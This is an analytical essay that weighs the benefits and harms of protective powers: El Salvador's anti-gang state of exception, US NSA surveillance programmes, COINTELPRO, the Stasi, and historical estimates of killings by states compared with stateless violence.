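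### Arrests and deaths in custody

By October 2026, the government had detained 93,000 people, and the attorney general reported just over 10,500 convictions, according to La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos*. Almost 90% of those arrested therefore have no conviction. Bukele says the government has released about 8,000 of these people, whom his officials call part of a "margin of error". Socorro Jurídico Humanitario, a group that gives legal advice to prisoners' families, thinks a third of all detainees are innocent. At the end of 2024, about 3.3% of the country's men were in prison.

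Amnesty International reports at least 470 deaths in custody as of December 2025, and Socorro Jurídico reports 554 as of August 2026, according to Buitrago's *Régimen de excepción de Bukele* (2026). The figures differ mainly because of their dates. Socorro Jurídico's own count was 470 on 18 December 2025, according to El Salvador Now's *140 prisoners have died at Sonsonate's Jorge Mazzini Hospital* (2025).

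El Salvador Now's *Legal Humanitarian Aid records 530 deaths under the state of exception* (2026) explains that Socorro Jurídico's count of 530 deaths includes only prisoners who were still awaiting a fair trial, not convicted gang members. The group suspects that the true number is above 1,000, but the prison authority has sealed its own data on deaths for seven years. Socorro Jurídico also says 94% of the dead did not fit the profile of a gang member, which is hard for anyone else to check because their cases never reached a proper trial.

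Nearly a third of the deaths in custody followed a lack of care for chronic illness and another 30% involved violence, according to Socorro Jurídico's figures in The Tico Times' *500 prisoners die in El Salvador custody during Bukele anti-gang crackdown* (2026). Some of the sick prisoners might have died at home too. The emergency may therefore have caused fewer than 554 deaths, or more if many deaths are missing from the count.

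### How many lives did it save?

Police recorded 522 killings from April 2022 to the end of 2025. The number of lives saved depends on how many people the gangs and others would have killed without the state of exception.

| Killings per year without the emergency | Lives saved by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| 6,656, as in 2015 | about 24,400 |
| 1,147, as in 2021 | about 3,800 |
| Falling by 14% a year, as from 2020 to 2021 | about 2,400 |

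Measuring from 2015 credits the emergency with a fall that had mostly happened before it began. That baseline is more useful for understanding why many Salvadorans are grateful, since they remember how dangerous the country was. The 2021 baseline is much better for judging the emergency. Its estimate is also close to the one from the synthetic comparison, since four lives saved per 100,000 each quarter, in a country of about 6.3 million, come to about 3,800 over the same period if the effect lasted. Including the roughly 150 uncounted deaths would lower each estimate only slightly.

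Even the lowest estimate of lives saved is far above the 470 deaths in custody by then, and above the 1,000 that Socorro Jurídico suspects. Judged by deaths alone, the emergency probably saved several times as many people as it killed.

A count of deaths leaves out most of what prisoners lost. The prison population grew by about 60,000 in 2022. If it stayed that high for three years and a third of the extra prisoners were innocent, innocent people would have spent 60,000 years in prison by the end of 2025. If each person saved from murder would otherwise have lost 45 years of life, saving 3,800 people would preserve about 170,000 years. On these assumptions, the gain is still larger than the loss, but it went to different people.

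### Courts, elections and critics

Bukele's party removed two important checks on his power before the emergency began. In May 2021, its majority in the legislature dismissed the attorney general and the judges of the constitutional court, and appointed replacements in the same session. Amnesty International argues that the weakened courts made abuses under the emergency easier. The new court endorsed Bukele's re-election, although the constitution prohibited it, and he began a second term in June 2024.

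On 31 July 2025, the legislature ended limits on presidential re-election, lengthened the term from five years to six, abolished the runoff and brought the next election forward to February 2027. It approved and ratified all this in one day, according to 14ymedio's *Nayib Bukele, que busca un tercer mandato, defiende la reelección indefinida* (2026). Bukele, who is seeking a third term, defended unlimited re-election by listing 18 countries that he said also allow it. Of those, only Iceland allows it for a president. Most of the others have prime ministers, whom a parliament can usually remove between elections.

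The government has also pressured its critics. A Foreign Agents Law passed in May 2025 severely restricts organizations that receive foreign funding, and the government has promoted campaigns against the press and civil society, according to DPLF's *International jurists present report on crimes against humanity in El Salvador* (2026). The law is separate from the emergency and could outlast it. The emergency itself also discourages criticism, because critics know the police can arrest people without a warrant. Victims of the country's civil war told Amnesty International that "before we could at least talk", but now they fear reprisals or arrest.

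Polls show high approval for Bukele, mainly because violence has fallen, so he may be popular enough to win a fair election in 2027. A victory would therefore not show whether voters could still remove him if most of them wanted to.

### The case for the emergency and the case against it

Supporters compare the emergency with life under the gangs. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026), although critical of the government, describes decades of extortion, rape and forced recruitment of children. In El Día's *El miedo ahora es otro* (2026), preschool teacher Adélia Rosales points to the alley where five bodies turned up while she was taking her children to church. Ordinary trials work badly when witnesses live on streets that a gang controls. Earlier governments tried harsh policing and a truce, but neither brought lasting peace. The country report *Salvador. Situation sécuritaire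 depuis l'état d'urgence* (August 2025) found that extortion appeared to be falling and that gangs could no longer recruit in neighbourhoods they had lost, though they remained established in rural areas.

The El Día article also describes Marta Elena González, whose son died after his arrest under the emergency. Opponents compare the emergency with a crackdown in which detainees would have kept access to lawyers and judges. Locking up gang members probably saved many lives, but nobody has shown that denying them lawyers saved any. Santos and colleagues, who found such large benefits, think enforcement should operate within democratic limits. A more careful crackdown might have moved more slowly and let some killers go free, which could have led to more deaths, but no study has estimated how many.

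The case for declaring the emergency in 2022 is also separate from the case for keeping it now. Monthly arrests had returned to their earlier level by the end of 2022, and killings stayed low. Socorro Jurídico's count of deaths in custody rose by 84 between mid-December 2025 and August 2026, more than the 82 killings police recorded in all of 2025. Supporters reply that the gangs would kill far more people if they regrouped. They might, but the government could let the emergency lapse and still keep convicted gang members in prison.

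The value of being able to remove a government peacefully is harder to include. One reason it matters is that people who can't vote a government out may eventually fight it. El Salvador's civil war, which ended in 1992, killed about 75,000 people. If the emergency and the political changes around it raised the chance of a similar war, the expected deaths from that increase could be compared with the lives saved by the end of 2025, minus 470 deaths in custody. The lives saved would be greater as long as the added chance of war was below 32% with the 2015 baseline, 4.4% with the 2021 baseline and 2.6% if killings had kept falling.

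Few people would put the added chance above 32%, but a reasonable person could put it above or below 4.4%. The threshold would be higher if the emergency kept saving lives, or if it caused only part of the political damage, which seems likely because the legislature replaced the judges ten months before it began. The threshold would be lower for anyone who values choosing their government for its own sake, or who counts the years innocent people spent in prison.

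## How much safety have surveillance agencies bought with their powers?

Outsiders can at least roughly count the killings and prison deaths in El Salvador. A surveillance agency is harder to judge because its successes and abuses both tend to stay secret. The best evidence comes from the few occasions when outsiders have read an agency's files.

One of these followed the disclosures of Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In June 2013 he revealed that the NSA was collecting nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. For legal authority, the government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation.

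The NSA kept the records for five years. Once an official had reasonable suspicion that a number was connected to terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, then their contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, a search from one number would cover about 430,000 numbers.

### Fifty-four attacks

Two weeks after the first disclosures, President Obama said that surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats", according to ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013). General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that surveillance had helped prevent 50 attacks in 20 countries, including ten attacks in the United States, The Christian Science Monitor (2013) reported. One of his slides at a conference in Las Vegas read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED".

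These claims combined the telephone records with a different programme, which collected foreigners' messages under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). They also treated all 54 cases as attacks, although 12 concerned people who had given terrorists money or other support. At a later hearing, Alexander agreed, when asked by Senator Patrick Leahy, that the cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any link to the United States. WNYC Studios' *Not All Plots, Not All Thwarted* broadcast a recording of the exchange. According to a transcript on the blog emptywheel, Leahy also cited the NSA's deputy director, who had found only one case that depended on the bulk telephone records.

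An agency that wants to keep a surveillance power has reason to overstate what that power achieves. But the power may still have been useful, even though the agency inflated its total of successes.

### What the telephone records added

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal body whose members could read classified files, examined the 12 of the 54 cases that involved Section 215. It asked what the records had contributed and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting particular people's records. The programme's marginal protection is whatever the records contributed beyond what those narrower requests could have achieved.

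In five of the twelve cases, the telephone records only helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In six of the other seven, they mostly repeated what the FBI had learned by other means. One of those six was Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was already watching an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and it found Zazi when he emailed the courier to ask about mixing explosives. The telephone records later supplied a number the FBI didn't have for one of Zazi's accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the man.

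In the last case, in San Diego, the records linked Basaaly Moalin's telephone indirectly to a number that the NSA was tracking in Somalia. A court later convicted him and three others of sending money to the armed group al-Shabaab. The Board called this the only time in seven years that the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. But the FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number was already linked to other open investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ruled that the collection had been illegal, and said that officials' public statements had given the wrong impression of how much the records had mattered.

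The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a "concrete difference" to the outcome. It recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members disagreed.

There are two good arguments on the other side. Intelligence work is cumulative, as the Board acknowledged, so a source can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. Seven years is also a short time to look for rare events. Even if bulk records stopped a major attack once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing no success in seven years would be about 50%.

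The second argument needs a plausible case in which only bulk records would have worked. Officials cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA heard the calls but didn't know where they came from. However, the CIA already knew that he had a US visa and didn't tell the FBI, and the Board thought that finding his number would not have required everyone's records. The bulk programme was faster than sending requests to each company, and it didn't rely on companies to keep records, which they had to do for only 18 months. But those advantages didn't change the result in any of the 12 cases.

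### A hundred million dollars and two new leads

Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Under the new one, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to get the records of a suspect's contacts and of those people's contacts. The NSA still received more than 434 million call records in 2018, from orders aimed at only 11 targets.

The Board reported in 2020 that the new programme had cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and led to 15 intelligence reports. Two of them gave the FBI information it didn't already have. After one, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action. After the other, it opened a foreign intelligence investigation, whose outcome is not public.

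By then the NSA had given up the programme. In 2018 it deleted all the records it had collected under the new law, because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It stopped collecting in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed the next year. So an agency does sometimes give up a power, in this case one that was expensive, caused legal trouble and yielded almost nothing.

### The stronger case for Section 702

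Section 702 is meant for collecting emails like the ones that exposed Zazi. It lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each person. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the programme covers hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and that officials say over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it.

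That percentage measures how much officials use the information, not how much harm it prevents. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's separate report on Section 702, published in July 2014, provides better evidence. In about 30 of the cases the board reviewed, investigators first learned of unknown terrorists or plots through Section 702. In about 20 others, it helped an existing investigation. The board had found almost no value in the telephone records, but with the same kind of access it thought this programme was valuable.

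Section 702 also adds less protection than the list of successes suggests, because the government has another way to monitor some of the same people. It can ask the court for an order against one person if it shows probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. An al-Qaeda courier would probably qualify, but someone who merely knows something useful about a foreign weapons programme might not. The government also could not prepare hundreds of thousands of applications. Section 702 therefore adds the most protection where the government has many targets and little evidence about each.

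Most of the risk to Americans comes from searches of messages the NSA has collected. When a foreign target writes to an American, the NSA gets both sides of the exchange, and the FBI can search for the American's name without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate and for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020.

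Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches surveillance data for information about an American. The FBI replies that it often runs these searches at the start of an inquiry, before it has probable cause, and that it uses some to warn victims of foreign hackers. In 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie.

Congress extended Section 702 for only two years that time, and the fight resumed in April 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), Republicans worried about privacy defeated two longer renewals, so Congress passed short extensions instead. Section 702 expired on 12 June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.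 The NSA's capability had not changed, but many legislators now expected more harm from it because of who would be in charge.

Collection didn't stop in June. The court had approved the procedures on 17 March, and the Brennan Center, which favours reform, explains that approvals stay valid for their full year even if the law expires, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary". Under such an order, the president would be acting without a statute.

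In November 2026, supporters were trying to renew the law before the new Democratic majority takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes one plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to renew the law quickly because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms such as a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

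### How many attacks must a budget prevent?

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart worked out a way to judge security spending when nobody knows how many attacks it has stopped. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they calculated how many attacks there would have to be for the spending to pay for itself. A measure breaks even when:

cost per year = attacks per year without it × loss per attack × share of the loss it prevents

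They applied this formula to the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic security above its pre-September 2001 level. They assumed that the older measures already removed half the risk and that the new spending removed another 45%, a generous estimate of its effect. The losses include deaths, valued at about $6.5 million each. The table shows the results for attacks of different sizes.

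| Loss per attack | Attacks needed without any security | Attacks the new spending would then prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (a car bomb in a busy square) | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $5 billion (several bombs on public transport) | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion (similar to September 2001) | One every 14 months | One every 32 months |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear explosion in a large city) | One every 30 years | One every 67 years |

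Mueller and Stewart stressed the first row, which comes to more than four attacks a day. No evidence suggests that terrorists were attempting anything close to that.

Their critics can point to the last row. If a few huge attacks cause most of the expected harm, a count of ordinary plots is a poor measure of what security is worth. Data on past attacks support part of this argument. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) fitted statistical curves to the death tolls of terrorist attacks worldwide and estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 2001 over four decades at between 11% and 35%. Such an attack was therefore unlikely but not extraordinary, and a decade without one is weak evidence that the danger has gone.

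For nuclear terrorism, there are no past attacks to fit a curve to. Mueller has argued that terrorists would have to get through about 20 difficult steps, from obtaining the material to setting off the bomb. If each step had a 50% chance of failing, the plan would succeed about once in a million attempts. But the steps aren't independent, because a group with the money and skill to steal enough uranium is also more likely than average to manage the rest. The true chance of success could be far higher than one in a million and still be small.

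The reply justifies only spending that reduces the risk of the catastrophe. Guards at an office building might stop a gunman, but they would not stop a nuclear bomb in a shipping container. Anyone who counts the rare disasters a protector might prevent should also count the rare disasters it might cause. Mueller and Stewart's formula leaves out abuse and takeover, so a security agency could pass their test and still raise net risk.

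The telephone programme that ended in 2019 cost about $25 million a year, so it would have paid for itself by preventing one $100 million attack in four years, but the main objection to it was never financial.

### COINTELPRO

Measuring the harm also requires access to an agency's internal files. In March 1971, burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. One document carried the word COINTELPRO, the FBI's name for a set of secret programmes it had run against domestic groups since 1956. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended the programmes within two months.

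In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the FBI had approved 2,370 COINTELPRO actions against Communists, the Ku Klux Klan, black political groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and tried to get people fired. They sent the leader of a Chicago gang a forged letter saying that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, knowing that he might attack them first. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King a recording from bugged hotel rooms and a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

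The committee also looked for benefits. Congress's auditors had reviewed the FBI's domestic intelligence work, and their findings implied that 1.3% of more than 17,000 investigations of individuals in 1974 ended in a conviction. The FBI learned in advance of any activity, legal or illegal, in about 2% of the investigations. Some protection could be missing from these figures, since an informer can stop violence without an arrest, and the operations against the Klan probably did weaken a group that murdered people. But many targets had done nothing violent. The FBI had investigated the NAACP, the country's main black civil rights organization, for 25 years without finding that Communists controlled it.

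Other agencies also went beyond their purpose. The CIA opened nearly 250,000 letters, and the NSA obtained copies of millions of private telegrams. For most of this time, few people outside these agencies asked what they were doing.

The reforms were substantial. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that tied domestic investigations to evidence of violence or crime. Both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees, and a new law limited FBI directors to ten years in office, after Hoover had held the job for 48. FISA created the special court in 1978. The number of open domestic security investigations fell from more than 21,000 in 1973 to 626 in September 1976, although some may have been reclassified rather than closed.

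The correction was partial. In the 1980s the FBI investigated Americans who opposed US policy in El Salvador, and a Senate committee later concluded that the FBI should never have opened much of the inquiry. Weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk without asking the FISA court. The court approved the collection in 2006, in secret and after hearing only the government. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act had never provided an adequate legal basis for it.

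### The Stasi

No independent court or elected parliament restrained the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. By 1989 it employed about 91,000 people and ran at least 170,000 unofficial informers in a country of 16 million. It called itself the shield and sword of the ruling party, which it served loyally and never tried to overthrow. A protector can therefore be under its rulers' firm control and still do great harm to everyone else.

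In the 1970s the Stasi increasingly used *Zersetzung*, or decomposition, to harm people without a trial. Officers spread rumours about a person's sex life, arranged failures at work, or entered a flat and moved things around until friends thought the person was mad. Some COINTELPRO actions were very similar. But the Stasi could also imprison people, and no newspaper could expose it. West Germany bought the freedom of more than 33,000 East German political prisoners.

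The Stasi's surveillance protected East Germany's ruling party only until 1989. Its reports described the public's anger fairly accurately, but the party couldn't use arrests to stop protests by hundreds of thousands of people.

Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch estimated the lasting damage from Stasi surveillance in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already poor or discontented, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading. Each East German district had its own Stasi administration, and some recruited more intensively than others. The economists therefore compared neighbouring counties that lay on opposite sides of a district border but should otherwise have been much alike. They used only the part of each county's informer numbers that the district's general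 policy could explain, so that local discontent would not distort the result.

More Stasi informers led to less trust in other people and in institutions after German reunification, as well as lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. These effects lasted for many years after the Stasi was gone. An economy depends on people dealing with strangers, lending them money and telling a boss about a mistake. People who learned that a colleague might be an informer had reason to avoid all three.

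The study assumes that surveillance was the main thing that changed at district borders. This is more plausible because Berlin decided most of East Germany's economic policy, but district party leaders may have differed in other ways. The study also compares levels of surveillance within a dictatorship. It does not estimate how collecting telephone records or searching emails affects trust in a democracy, where people may not know about the surveillance and can complain when they find out.

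### What secrecy hides

An agency that stops an attack may have to keep quiet to protect the informer or the phone tap that revealed it. Some plots also fail without anyone knowing why, for example because the plotters feared surveillance and stayed off the phone. The public record therefore misses some successes, but it also misses abuses, which agencies have a stronger motive to hide and victims may never discover. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general listed 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance, some of them to spy on lovers. Several came to light only because the employee confessed, sometimes before or during a lie-detector test.

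These two gaps don't cancel out, because an agency can disclose its best successes when it needs public support, as the NSA did in 2013. The government had every reason to put its best cases on the list of 54, and it could show the Board the secret details. If the best 12 were this weak, the cases it left out were probably no better.

The Board also saw no evidence of bad faith or significant deliberate misuse in the telephone programme. This finding deserves less confidence than its other one, because the government had searched for successes to show the Board, but nobody had the same reason to search for abuses. The finding is still some evidence, since the Board read the court's files on rule-breaking and spoke to critics.

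Evidence about the worst agencies also depends on how their secrets came out. Historians can study the Stasi closely because East Germany collapsed and citizens occupied the agency's offices before officers could destroy all the files. A burglary exposed COINTELPRO, and a leak exposed the telephone programme. Agencies that kept better control of their files may look less abusive than they were.

### Oversight and capability

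In 2013, the NSA could search more communications in an hour than the Stasi could read in years. Yet the Stasi did far more known harm, even though it steamed open letters and relied on neighbours to inform. This comparison alone proves little, since the Stasi served a dictatorship and the NSA a democracy, but it shows that technical power is a poor measure of how dangerous an agency is in a given year.

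Comparing an agency with itself over time is more informative. In two cases, oversight reduced the opportunities for abuse without taking away the power to collect. The FBI had much the same staff and equipment in 1976 as in 1973, but it had far fewer domestic investigations open after Congress and the attorney general began to examine them. The FBI also searched Section 702 data for Americans about 3 million times in 2021 but only about 119,000 times in 2022. More than half of the 2021 searches came from one investigation of Russian hackers, but the FBI had also tightened its rules. Agents now had to choose to include Section 702 data in a search, which the system had previously done automatically, and they needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. By 2024 the number of searches was below 6,000, while the NSA was watching more foreigners than before.

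In both cases, the strongest pressure came after outsiders learned what the FBI had done. An overseer who hears only from the agency can miss much of what the agency does or, like the FISA court in 2006, approve it. Oversight also tends to fail when people are most afraid, as it did in the autumn of 2001. An official who evades the rules at such a time can use every file and computer the agency already has, including those earlier officials used with care.

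## Have weak states or strong states killed more people?

Hobbes thought people had more to fear from one another than from a ruler, while Locke feared the ruler more. Neither had figures, but researchers have since made rough estimates of how many people governments have killed and how many died violently where no government protected them.

### Rummel's count

In *20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987. He thought the true number could be near 360 million. Battles in international and civil wars killed about 38.5 million over the same period.

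Rummel called this kind of murder democide. His *Definition of Democide* applies the term to any intentional killing of unarmed people by a government. The term also covers deaths from reckless disregard for life, such as deaths in deadly labour camps, in the indiscriminate bombing of cities, or in famines that officials knowingly make worse. It leaves out executions for crimes such as murder, the killing of armed rioters, and civilian deaths in attacks on military targets.

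Totalitarian governments committed about 138 million of these murders and democracies about 2 million. Most of the democracies' victims were foreigners in wartime. Rummel concluded that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely." But he ranked governments by how arbitrarily they could act, not by how much they could do. The United States was far more capable in 1975 than Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, who killed a larger share of their own people than any other government on his list. His figures are therefore better evidence about constraints on governments than about their capability.

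Many of the figures are also too high. The historian Timothy Snyder drew on research in archives that opened after the Soviet Union fell for *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?* (2011), in The New York Review of Books. He attributes about 6 million deliberate killings to Stalin's government, or 9 million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included. Rummel's figure for Stalin is over 42 million, according to *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018). Using Snyder's 9 million instead would lower Rummel's total to about 137 million, still more than three times the number of battle deaths.

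The problem extends beyond Stalin. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) found that Rummel's estimates for communist Yugoslavia relied largely on hearsay and highly biased authors. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, but they may not if one side exaggerates more. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff admired the scale of his work, but she also thought he nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses.

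Judgements about intent can matter even more than counting errors. Rummel at first classed none of the deaths in China's famine of 1958–62 as murder, but later decided that all 38 million were. That decision added about as many deaths to his total as all the century's battles had caused up to 1987. He also added 50 million deaths in colonies, bringing his total for the whole century to 262 million, according to a web page also called *20th Century Democide*.

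### A more cautious count

In *Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention*, the economists Anderton and Brauer (2021) estimate that mass atrocities have killed about 100 million people since 1900. They combined several datasets of episodes that killed at least 1,000 unarmed civilians. The total is conservative because it leaves out smaller episodes and those without a death estimate. But where two datasets covered the same episode, they used the higher figure (Anderton and Brauer 2020, *Appendix A to Mass Atrocities and Their Prevention*), which makes the individual entries less conservative.

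A handful of episodes dominate the death total. An earlier version of *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer 2019) gives death tolls for the six largest, which add up to about 73 million. Two were in China, two were in the Soviet Union, and Germany and Japan committed one each. An estimate of how dangerous governments are therefore depends heavily on how likely such an episode is to happen again, and six cases are very few to judge from.

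Governments have committed the largest massacres, but where the state is weak, other armed groups often kill more people. Between 1989 and 2017, states committed 36 mass atrocities that killed about 1.9 million people, while rebels, militias and other groups committed 39 that killed about 250,000. In a separate dataset of attacks on civilians in Africa, most of them much smaller, state forces caused 16.5% of the deaths, compared with 37% for rebels and 30% for militias.

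Some of these groups began as protectors. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence against civilians in 2025, the most since 1994. The main reason was a series of massacres in El Fasher, Sudan, after a paramilitary alliance captured the city. The alliance's main force, the Rapid Support Forces, grew out of militias that Sudan's government had armed to fight rebels. Attributing these deaths only to a non-state group leaves out the government's role in creating it.

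### Violence without a state

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that states have greatly reduced violence. In his sample of prehistoric burial sites, an average of 15% of people had died violently. The figure was about 25% for more recent stateless societies that lived by both hunting and farming. For the world in the twentieth century, it was about 3%, including genocides and man-made famines. Using Rummel's 262 million and adding battle deaths raises the share only to about 5%.

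Measuring deaths per person per year makes it easier to compare a small tribe with a large country. The Soviet figures below are based on the assumption that Stalin ruled about 170 million people for 25 years. The range for Cambodia reflects Rummel's estimate and a lower one that Harff came to prefer.

| Population | Deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| World in the twentieth century (Pinker) | 60 |
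| El Salvador in 2015 (homicides) | 103 |
| Soviet Union under Stalin (Snyder's count) | about 210 |
| Pinker's average for stateless societies (war only) | 524 |
| Soviet Union under Stalin (Rummel's count) | about 1,000 |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | about 4,500 to 8,000 |

Stalin's rule was either much safer or much more dangerous than Pinker's average stateless society, depending on which death count is used. Cambodia was far more dangerous by any count. A state can therefore be more dangerous than no state, even if most states are not.

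Pinker's average may be too high. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued in 2013 that Pinker's list of prehistoric sites consists largely of places with unusually many violent deaths, which archaeologists are more likely to write about. Studies of recent tribes are also flawed, because traders, settlers and colonial armies had often disrupted the tribes' lives before anyone counted their dead. However, *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* found enough injured skeletons, from a period Pinker had hardly covered, to reject the idea that these farmers were peaceful. It also found that the scale of violence changed greatly once farming began, so there is probably no single rate of violent death for people without a state.

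Another objection is that death rates depend on population size. A raid that kills five people in a band of 100 kills 5% of them, whereas a country of 100 million would have to lose 5 million people to match it. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt argued that larger populations lose a smaller share of their people in war because of their size, and that people in states are no less violent. The choice of measure also affects whether war appears to have declined in modern times. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) found no decline in the size of wars between 1816 and 2007 in the raw death tolls, but a likely decline from 1947 after dividing by world population. Risk per person is the better measure of whether a state makes people safer, whatever it implies about human nature.

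*Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* cites a review of 21 societies in which 56% of violent deaths came from violence within a community and 38% from violence between communities. Much of the protection a state could have added would therefore have come from courts and police, who don't need an army's weapons.

States have not clearly been gentler towards outsiders. A 2025 comparison of many cultures, *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, reached the conclusion in its title. Pinker credited colonial governments with suppressing wars between tribes, while Rummel held them responsible for about 50 million deaths. Both could be right, but determining whether colonized people became safer requires counting both the deaths colonial rule prevented and the deaths it caused.

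### Somalia without a government

Somalia's national government collapsed in 1991, and nothing replaced it for years. In *Better off stateless*, the economist Peter Leeson (2007) compared the last years of President Siad Barre's rule with the early 2000s and argued that the old government had done its citizens more harm than good. An early version of the paper reported that Somalis were better off in the later period on nearly all of 18 measures of development. Infant mortality and extreme poverty had fallen, but school enrolment had fallen too.

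Technology and medicine were improving in most poor countries, so some of this progress might have happened anyway. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh addressed this in *Somalia after state collapse* by comparing Somalia with other African countries, and found that its relative performance had improved too. But they warned readers to treat all the data with extreme caution.

A bigger problem is that Leeson's comparison skips the civil war and famine of the early 1990s, which probably killed more than 200,000 people. Anyone deciding whether to let a bad government fall has to count the deaths during the collapse as well as conditions ten years later. Barre's last years were also an unusually low standard, since in 1988 his forces bombed the northern city of Hargeisa and killed tens of thousands of civilians. Figures for Somalia also generally include Somaliland in the north, which built its own government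 after 1991. Leeson's evidence supports his narrower claim that a predatory state can be worse than none. He did not argue that Somalis would have been worse off with a limited government, and his evidence doesn't show it.

### Why a settled bandit takes less

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why people might prefer even a selfish ruler to anarchy. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit, so people produce little. A bandit who settles down and drives off his rivals can rob the same people every year, so he gains by taking only part of what they produce. He also gains by protecting them and building things that make them richer. If he takes 40% of all output, an irrigation canal pays for itself for him once it adds output worth 2.5 times its cost. His subjects would benefit from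 many less profitable projects that he has no reason to build.

A ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose farmers produce 100 units a year as long as the ruler takes no more than 40, but produce nothing more if he ever takes everything. If his chance of surviving in power each year is p, he can expect 40/(1 − p) units in total by taking 40 a year. If p is 90%, that comes to 400, far more than the 100 he would get by seizing a whole harvest. If p is below 60%, it comes to less than 100, so he does better to seize the whole harvest at once. A ruler who expects his enemies to remove him soon therefore takes everything he can, like a roving bandit.

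Making a dictator less secure can make him more dangerous. Elected leaders also expect to leave office within a few years, but courts can stop them from seizing property and can punish them afterwards. Olson thought that lasting democracies protect property well because the courts and respect for law that keep a democracy going also protect property.

Olson's theory explains theft better than mass murder. Stalin expected to rule for life, and still killed millions of people who could have worked and paid taxes. Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner model one reason a ruler might do this. In their model, which Anderton and Brauer describe, mass killing becomes more likely when a country's wealth comes more from natural resources than from labour. A ruler who lives off oil loses little income when he kills his subjects, so he has less of the settled bandit's reason to protect them.

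### A race between state and society

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a capable state and a society able to control it. People without a state live in fear of violence or under oppressive customs, but the state becomes a despot if society isn't organized. Each has to grow stronger to keep up with the other, which they call the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

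The two sides can compete for a long time if they start fairly evenly matched. If one is far ahead, the other may give up, because further effort would hardly change who wins. The same shock can therefore have opposite effects in different places. Acemoglu and Robinson say that the pressure of war helped make Prussia more despotic, but helped Switzerland build a state that its citizens controlled. In Montenegro, where clans were strong, that pressure did not produce much of a state.

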